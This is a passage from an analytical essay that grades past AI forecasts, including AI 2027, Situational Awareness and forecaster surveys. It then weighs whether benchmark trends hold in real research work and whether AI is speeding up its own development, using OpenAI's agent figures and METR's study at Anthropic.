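
Working self-driving cars also arrived long before they were widely used. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, but only in part of Phoenix, and Tesla didn't start a small pilot until 2025. Prospect attributes the delay to the number of unusual situations cars encounter, such as a box falling off a lorry.

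Some of the dates the AI executives predicted have also passed. In March 2024, Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. In 2025, GPT-5 fell far short of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, so Musk was wrong by any demanding standard.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later said this had come true inside Anthropic, while programmers elsewhere were still writing much of their own. He had not specified whose code he meant, so he and his critics could both claim to be right.

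Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which is now months away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* states this prediction more precisely and gives it a probability of about 6%. That 6% forecast will get a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.88 if such an AI arrives in time and 0.004 if it doesn't.

### How close the scenarios came

A scenario is harder to score than a probability, because it contains dozens of linked predictions and its author may not expect them all to come true. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year scenario for the next five years of AI. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed some exceptions. Kokotajlo had predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would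 beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He had also expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen.

Two of these misses were events that came sooner than Kokotajlo expected, and the third was an effect on society that was weaker than he predicted. Alexander is hardly an independent judge, though. He was introducing *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote with Kokotajlo, and Kokotajlo's record was a reason to take it seriously.

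Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that AI had moved at about 65% of its predicted pace in 2025. They calculated this figure by averaging the predictions within each category before combining the categories. A simple average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. They preferred 65% because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they thought deserved less weight. They also judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace, but admitted that some were easy. One passage, about how companies train their models to follow written rules, was already true when they published it.

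The details are mixed:

| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a software test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June | October |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The grade for the time-horizon forecast depends on which curve the grader uses. Measured progress was at 104% of the pace of one curve from the forecasters' model, but 66% of the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. A grader could therefore honestly call the forecast almost perfect or much too fast.

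Lifland and Kokotajlo used the 65% figure to adjust their dates. The scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, 21 months becomes 32, which moves the start to December 2027. They then moved it to mid-2028 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. At the time, Kokotajlo's own median for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

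It is also unclear what grade would count as a success. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. But one of the scenario's authors, in a comment below *My AI predictions for 2027*, puts it at roughly the 80th percentile for speed. Someone with that view should have thought there was about an 80% chance that progress would be slower than in the scenario.

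Outsiders have mostly argued about the grades instead of producing their own. In replies to an assessment on Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that a very low mark for AI's effect on research speed was mainly due to a revised estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. A reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's post objected that they hadn't said which company was in the lead. Another reader had thought progress was slower than in the scenario, but was still surprised by a figure as low as 65%.

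Someone other than its author has graded *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* leaves open his forecast of AGI by 2027 and finds no sign yet of the formal government AGI project he expected by 2027 or 2028. It also puts AI revenue well below the roughly $100 billion a year he sketched, with OpenAI at about $25 billion and Anthropic at about $20 billion in spring 2026.

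That last grade was soon out of date. In August, Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* and The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* reported annualised revenues for Anthropic and OpenAI that add up to more than $105 billion.

### Do forecasters underestimate tests and overestimate effects?

A popular reading of this record is that people underestimate how well AI will do on tests and overestimate its effects on the world. That fits Hinton's forecast and the ones about robotaxis and the Olympiad, and it would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption takes much longer than invention.

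In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) tested 69 forecasts for bias after they had come due. Metaculus users had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, but that result was compatible with no bias. When Prieto pooled all the questions, the errors cancelled out.

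Prieto doubted that the other measures were very informative about AI's effects. Many of the supercomputers in the computing questions run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the forecasts also resolved before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon afterwards.

A survey about 2025 gives a more recent test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of 421 people with the results at the end of the year:

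| Question | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity contest tasks | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| Machine-learning research tasks (1 = strong human solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
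| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |

The benchmark forecasts no longer have a consistent bias. The forecast for SWE-bench may have been better than it looks. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of 138 problems it audited had faulty tests that reject correct answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%, below both the survey's 88% and *AI 2027*'s 85%.

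Revenue is the biggest problem for the pattern, because it measures what customers will pay for AI, and forecasters still guessed only about half the true figure. The survey gave them an outdated baseline of $4.7 billion, which Epoch AI estimates should have been about $6.4 billion. The more optimistic forecasters tripled their baseline, but tripling the corrected one would have given $19.2 billion, which was still too low. Cotra, who came third in the survey, also guessed too low on revenue, at $17 billion, even though she guessed too high on nearly every benchmark.

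In January 2026 she forecast a combined $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by the end of the year. By August, the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic alone had nearly reached that.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for AI acting on its own. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is

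$$\frac{0.4^2+0.7^2+0.35^2}{3}\approx 0.26$$

which is slightly worse than saying 50% every time. Most of the damage comes from the 30%, because forecasters underestimated how much a model could help a person with little training to make such weapons.

The accuracy of a forecast probably depends as much on who makes it as on what it is about. The 421 forecasters were mostly people who follow AI closely, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. They, Cotra and the *AI 2027* group were about right or too high on many benchmarks, while the generalist superforecasters of 2022 were far too low. Simply adding a few points to every benchmark forecast is therefore a poor way to correct for past errors.

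Forecasters expected too much too soon when the result depended on self-driving cars handling real streets or on the public changing its mind. Revenue can grow much faster, because a company can sell more to customers who already use its models without waiting for a hospital or a city to reorganise.

Few forecasts of job losses can be checked yet. The best-known estimate, by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne in 2013, put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually be lost, though many people took the figure as a forecast that nearly half would disappear. Hinton's mistake is memorable partly because people could check his claim, but one wrong forecast can't establish that forecasts of job losses are usually too high.

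### Which forecasts people grade

Forecasts that come true are more likely to be remembered. Suppose 100 people each write a five-year scenario, and each has a 5% chance of being broadly right by luck. About five will be right, and readers will probably hear only about those five. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was detailed enough that luck alone probably doesn't explain its accuracy, but nobody has graded all the scenarios written that year, so it is hard to say how impressive his was.

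Forecasts that were badly wrong also get attention, especially when the forecaster was eminent. Sceptics often cite Simon and Hinton, but few people remember the researchers of the 1960s who expected AI to take a century. A collection of well-known forecasts will therefore contain too many that were strikingly right or badly wrong, and too few that were slightly wrong.

Grading forecasts before their target dates also biases the results. In 2025, a forecast of Olympiad gold in 2035 could be proved too slow but not too fast, because 2035 had not arrived. The same is true today of the expert panel's 2030 date for eight-hour tasks. Early gradings of long-range forecasts therefore find a larger share too slow than a final count would.

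Benchmark forecasts can also miss by more in one direction than the other. The best score can't fall, so when the Hypermind forecasters predicted that it would rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, they could be at most 5.8 points too high but as much as 87 points too low. Careful forecasters allow for this by giving some probability to very high scores. Steinhardt took this into account and found that the true result was still far outside the range they thought likely.

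The tournament's experts were not a typical sample either. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement point out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about AI. The experts' better results on the AI questions may not carry over to AI researchers in general.

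Registering forecasts before anyone knows the answers removes much of this bias if someone later scores all of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets.

Other questions in the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the superforecasters will score 0.98 and the experts 0.83. If he hasn't, both groups will score below 0.01.

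## Whether benchmark trends hold in real work and whether AI is speeding up its own development

Extending a trend can give the wrong date for powerful AI if the trend measures something other than useful work, or if whatever drives the trend changes. New evidence on both problems came out in November 2026. OpenAI published figures showing that its agents do everyday research far less well than benchmarks suggest. METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, concluded that AI was probably speeding up AI development at Anthropic. OpenAI's figures are a reason to expect powerful AI later than benchmark trends imply, and METR's conclusion is a reason to expect it sooner.

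### What METR's tasks leave out

METR has acknowledged that the tasks behind its time horizons differ from ordinary work. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes some of the differences: a program can score every task, the model never has to deal with other agents, and few tasks limit resources or punish mistakes. Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) adds that real tasks are often connected to other tasks, that goals change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether someone did the job well.

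Witkin goes too far in concluding that METR's graph reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace office workers. A model that can't finish a tidy eight-hour programming task is unlikely to finish a messy one, although finishing the tidy task is much weaker evidence that it can finish the messy one.

In METR's update of 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by adding tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and some that are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models were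 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Training probably explains part of the difference. Companies improve their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check each attempt quickly. A computer can test a program in seconds, but it may take a year to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice.

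The results are good evidence that models' judgement lags behind their coding today, but weak evidence that it will continue to lag. Because a test design scores only if it is judged useful, models could get steadily better at designing tests for two years while still scoring zero, and then suddenly pass.

### OpenAI's agents at work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November, covers tasks that the company's researchers actually gave to AI agents. OpenAI estimated how long each task would have taken a person and how often the agents completed it on their own:

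| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The October success rates also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them. According to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, they succeeded 72% of the time at answering technical questions and 29% at building environments for training and testing models. They did worst at writing code for the systems that run finished models, succeeding 25% of the time. That is surprising if AI is strongest where a computer can check the result, though the coding tasks may have been longer or harder than the monitoring ones.

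OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. This could bias the trend in either direction. If researchers have learned what agents are good at, the success rate would rise even if the agents hadn't improved. If researchers now trust agents with harder work, the rise would understate the improvement. A fixed set of tasks would avoid this bias, but it would no longer reflect what people really use AI for.

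OpenAI's staff also described what agents still can't do. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the agents' work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) adds that researchers complained that the agents lack "research taste", which is a separate stage on the way to superintelligence in the AI Futures Model.

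Pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher's idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. This is a small sign that the models' research taste is improving, and it depends on researchers remembering correctly who thought of what.

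### Naam's argument that real work is falling behind

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses OpenAI's figures to argue that the famous charts of AI progress are badly misleading. His measure is the 80% horizon, the length of task that AI completes four times out of five. On METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026. On real research tasks, Naam puts the horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and, based on a similar chart Google has published, about nine minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment in the agents' favour for ambiguous or impossible requests.

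People have also used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to estimate horizons for newer models that METR hasn't tested. Naam finds these estimates 33 times too high for OpenAI's real work and 41 times too high for Google's. He finds the horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario more than 100 times too high.

Part of this gap comes from how METR times people. Its testers are skilled programmers, but an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times as fast. OpenAI's researchers are experts in their own work, so a task that takes one of them 16 minutes might count as nearly three hours on METR's scale. Naam acknowledges this but says a factor of ten doesn't explain a factor of 33. He is right, but the remaining factor of about three is less than two doublings, or around seven months if the horizon doubles every four months.

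His more important claim is that the gap is growing. A constant gap only delays a forecast, but a growing one means that the forecast has the wrong rate. A rough calculation from OpenAI's own figures suggests that this depends on which success rate one chooses. Suppose the typical task takes 2.8 hours in the shorter band and 5.7 in the longer one. Fitting the kind of curve that METR uses to each month's two success rates gives:

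| Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5.0 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 18.7 months |

Measured at 50% success, agents' performance on real research work has improved almost as fast as their performance on benchmarks, but at 80% success it has hardly improved. This means agents have become much more likely to finish a long task but only slightly more reliable on short ones. The 80% estimates are uncertain because they lie well outside the two bands, and a curve through only two points fits them exactly even if it is wrong elsewhere. But the October estimate happens to match Naam's.

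The difference matters a great deal for a forecast. The table extends three trends to a task that takes a person a working year, or 2,000 hours, at 80% success:

| Starting point | Doubling time | Date |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests, 4 hours in March 2026 | 4 months | March 2029 |
| OpenAI's tasks, 16 minutes in October 2026 | 4 months | Early 2031 |
| OpenAI's tasks, 16 minutes in October 2026 | 18.7 months | Late 2046 |

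Starting from real work instead of tests delays the predicted date by about two years, and using the slower growth rate adds nearly sixteen more. Seven months of data can't justify a twenty-year forecast, but they show why Naam and the AI Futures Project can look at the same companies and expect such different outcomes.

The best reply to Naam is that AI doesn't have to work alone to speed up research. A researcher who can quickly check an agent's work, discard the failures and try again may gain a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time. OpenAI's researchers act as if this were true. Agents now do the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5 earlier in the year, and the median researcher's usage would cost $2,400 a day at list prices. But heavy use doesn't prove that research is progressing faster, and OpenAI said in its September report that overall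 progress would probably not keep up with such measures because research has many possible bottlenecks.

### When self-improvement keeps accelerating

Whether recursive self-improvement keeps accelerating depends on how quickly research gets harder. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work.

Suppose that AI companies improve their software until the same chips do twice as much. Let $G$ be the factor by which this doubling raises research output, and $D$ the factor by which the next doubling needs more research than the last. Then

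$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}}=\frac{D}{G}$$

If $G$ is larger than $D$, each doubling takes less time than the one before, even if the company adds no people or chips. If $G$ is smaller, AI still helps, but progress gradually slows unless the company adds people or chips.

It might seem that $G$ should be 2, since the same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

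$$\text{research output}=\sqrt{\text{labour}\times\text{experiment compute}}$$

In this model, doubling the labour while holding experiment compute fixed multiplies output by only $\sqrt2$ (about 1.41). The table shows how long successive doublings would take if the first took eight months.

| What limits research | $G$ | $D$ | Months for the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour only | 2 | 1.5 | 8, 6, 4.5, 3.4 |
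| Labour and compute equally | 1.41 | 1.3 | 8, 7.4, 6.8, 6.2 |
| Labour and compute equally | 1.41 | 1.5 | 8, 8.5, 9.0, 9.5 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the next doubling takes 30% or 50% more research, yet progress speeds up in one and slows down in the other. It would be hard to measure $D$ precisely enough to tell them apart. The loop could also change over time, for example if AI learned to get more out of each experiment, or if the remaining ideas could be tested only on very large models. A July 2026 note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, listed by METR, discusses a new paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

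### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November is the most detailed outside study so far of whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length, they saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research AI had done by itself. They also interviewed about 15 key employees, though not on the most sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a small amount of information entirely.

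The unreleased models matter for METR's main estimate, which is that Anthropic's scores on its capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate of progress. Anthropic's previous estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7.

The estimate is less certain than its 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 suggests. Ben Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more of METR's own warnings. The index uses tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023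 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

METR also considered informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR called these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's gain isn't the whole company's. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised the company for relying on a staff survey, partly because its own research had shown that people judge such things badly. That survey had supported a reassuring conclusion, while the Slack polls pointed to an alarming one, so METR has discounted staff surveys that point in either direction.

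Its researchers found no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. But they weren't confident about this, because their view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as they learned more. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

The study's main weakness is that Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's 100-page report. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a reasonable argument, particularly for anyone who fears AI speeding up its own development, but outsiders have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.

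There are some reasons to trust it. METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free access to their models for testing. METR also doesn't seem to have been looking for this result. Mowshowitz says its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known researcher on AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR also criticised its host, Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

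### Other explanations for the speed-up

Even if the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled, AI may not be the main cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much of it came from AI.

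Naam also thinks much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, which is easier than moving ahead of them. Lorica's figure of 1.4, for a comparison that includes other companies, fits this explanation fairly well. So does OpenAI's version of the index, which has risen only about 1.2 times as fast as Epoch AI's.

METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Its estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration applies only to October 2026, and METR calls it very uncertain. Anthropic redacted the reasons for the estimate, so outsiders can't properly compare METR's explanation with that of Imas and Garicano. The two explanations may be compatible, if spending started the acceleration and AI has kept it going.

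### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and saw only the public version. She argues that if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more. Progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms, and only algorithmic progress has sped up, so it must be two to three times as fast as before. Since researchers also need compute for experiments, their labour must have become four to nine times as effective. They have also been using up the easy ideas faster, so she guesses the figure is now about ten.

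The calculation is worth repeating with other starting points. Take the earlier estimates that compute grows 4.5-fold a year, or 2.17 doublings, and that better algorithms contribute another 1.5 doublings. If total progress speeds up by a factor $s$ while compute grows as before, algorithms must speed up by

$$a=\frac{3.67s-2.17}{1.5}$$

and in Cotra's simple model, labour must become $a^2$ times as effective.

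| Overall speed-up caused by AI | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour must be this many times as effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 12 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 35 |

(This leaves out Cotra's adjustment for using up the easy ideas, which would raise the last column.)

Anthropic's staff said in the Slack polls that an overall doubling needs researchers to be 12 times as productive. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own rough figure of ten, but the agreement is less impressive because the polls are weak evidence.

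A survey at OpenAI points to a much smaller effect. The company asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If the remaining 60% could then do the same work as the whole team without agents, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. In the same model, that gain makes overall progress only about 1.1 times as fast. The staff may have named a low figure because they didn't want to lose their colleagues, and Anthropic's internal models may be more useful than OpenAI's. But the sevenfold difference between the two surveys is a good reason not to base a forecast on either.

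If Cotra is right that AI has already doubled the pace of progress, the pace might soon double again, and she says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that the loop keeps overcoming the growing difficulty of research. A twofold speed-up would show that AI is contributing a great deal of research, but not that $G$ is larger than $D$, because a company could get a large one-off boost from AI and then find that each further improvement takes longer.

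### What to look for in 2027

OpenAI could largely settle Naam's argument by publishing the same success rates again, preferably for a fixed set of tasks as well as the changing mix. By October 2027, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real work will be a little over two hours if it doubles every four months, but about 25 minutes if it continues to double every 18.7 months. Even a rough measurement would distinguish between the two.

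METR's tests of judgement are also worth repeating. If its staff begin to use tests that AI designed, models will have made progress on work where feedback is slow. If they still find none of the designs useful at the end of 2027, despite much better programming scores, forecasters should expect people to keep choosing what to research. AI could still speed up development considerably, but the speed of the loop would depend on how fast those people can decide.

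Whether the speed-up grows should help show what is causing the acceleration. A self-sustaining loop should push progress at Anthropic well beyond twice the old rate without faster growth in chips or staff. A steady rate of about twice the old one would be harder to interpret. Cotra points out that AI would have to help more and more just to maintain it, so the loop would be strong, but not strong enough to keep accelerating progress. A return towards the old rate would favour the explanations based on spending and catching up. Outsiders need figures for spending, staff and experiments, as well as test scores, to tell these explanations apart. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

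According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested another measure, the perplexity of its base models over time, which it has published. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to be a useful assistant. Perplexity is another way of expressing the model's loss, or prediction error, so a faster fall than scaling laws predict would suggest that algorithms are improving more quickly. Using perplexity avoids having to choose which benchmarks to include, but it would miss most of what reinforcement learning adds, and much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning.

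Some evidence is independent of the companies. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush at METR used public records to examine whether language models had raised the rate of discovery in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. If AI research is moving at several times its old speed, the speedup should eventually appear in such records, though secrecy about new algorithms could hide it for some time.

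A deliberate slowdown would make this evidence harder to interpret. If Anthropic holds back its models in 2027, as Dario Amodei has proposed the whole industry should, their scores may rise more slowly even if the loop is as strong as Cotra fears. Evaluators inside the companies would then have to estimate how fast progress could have been, which is harder than measuring actual progress.
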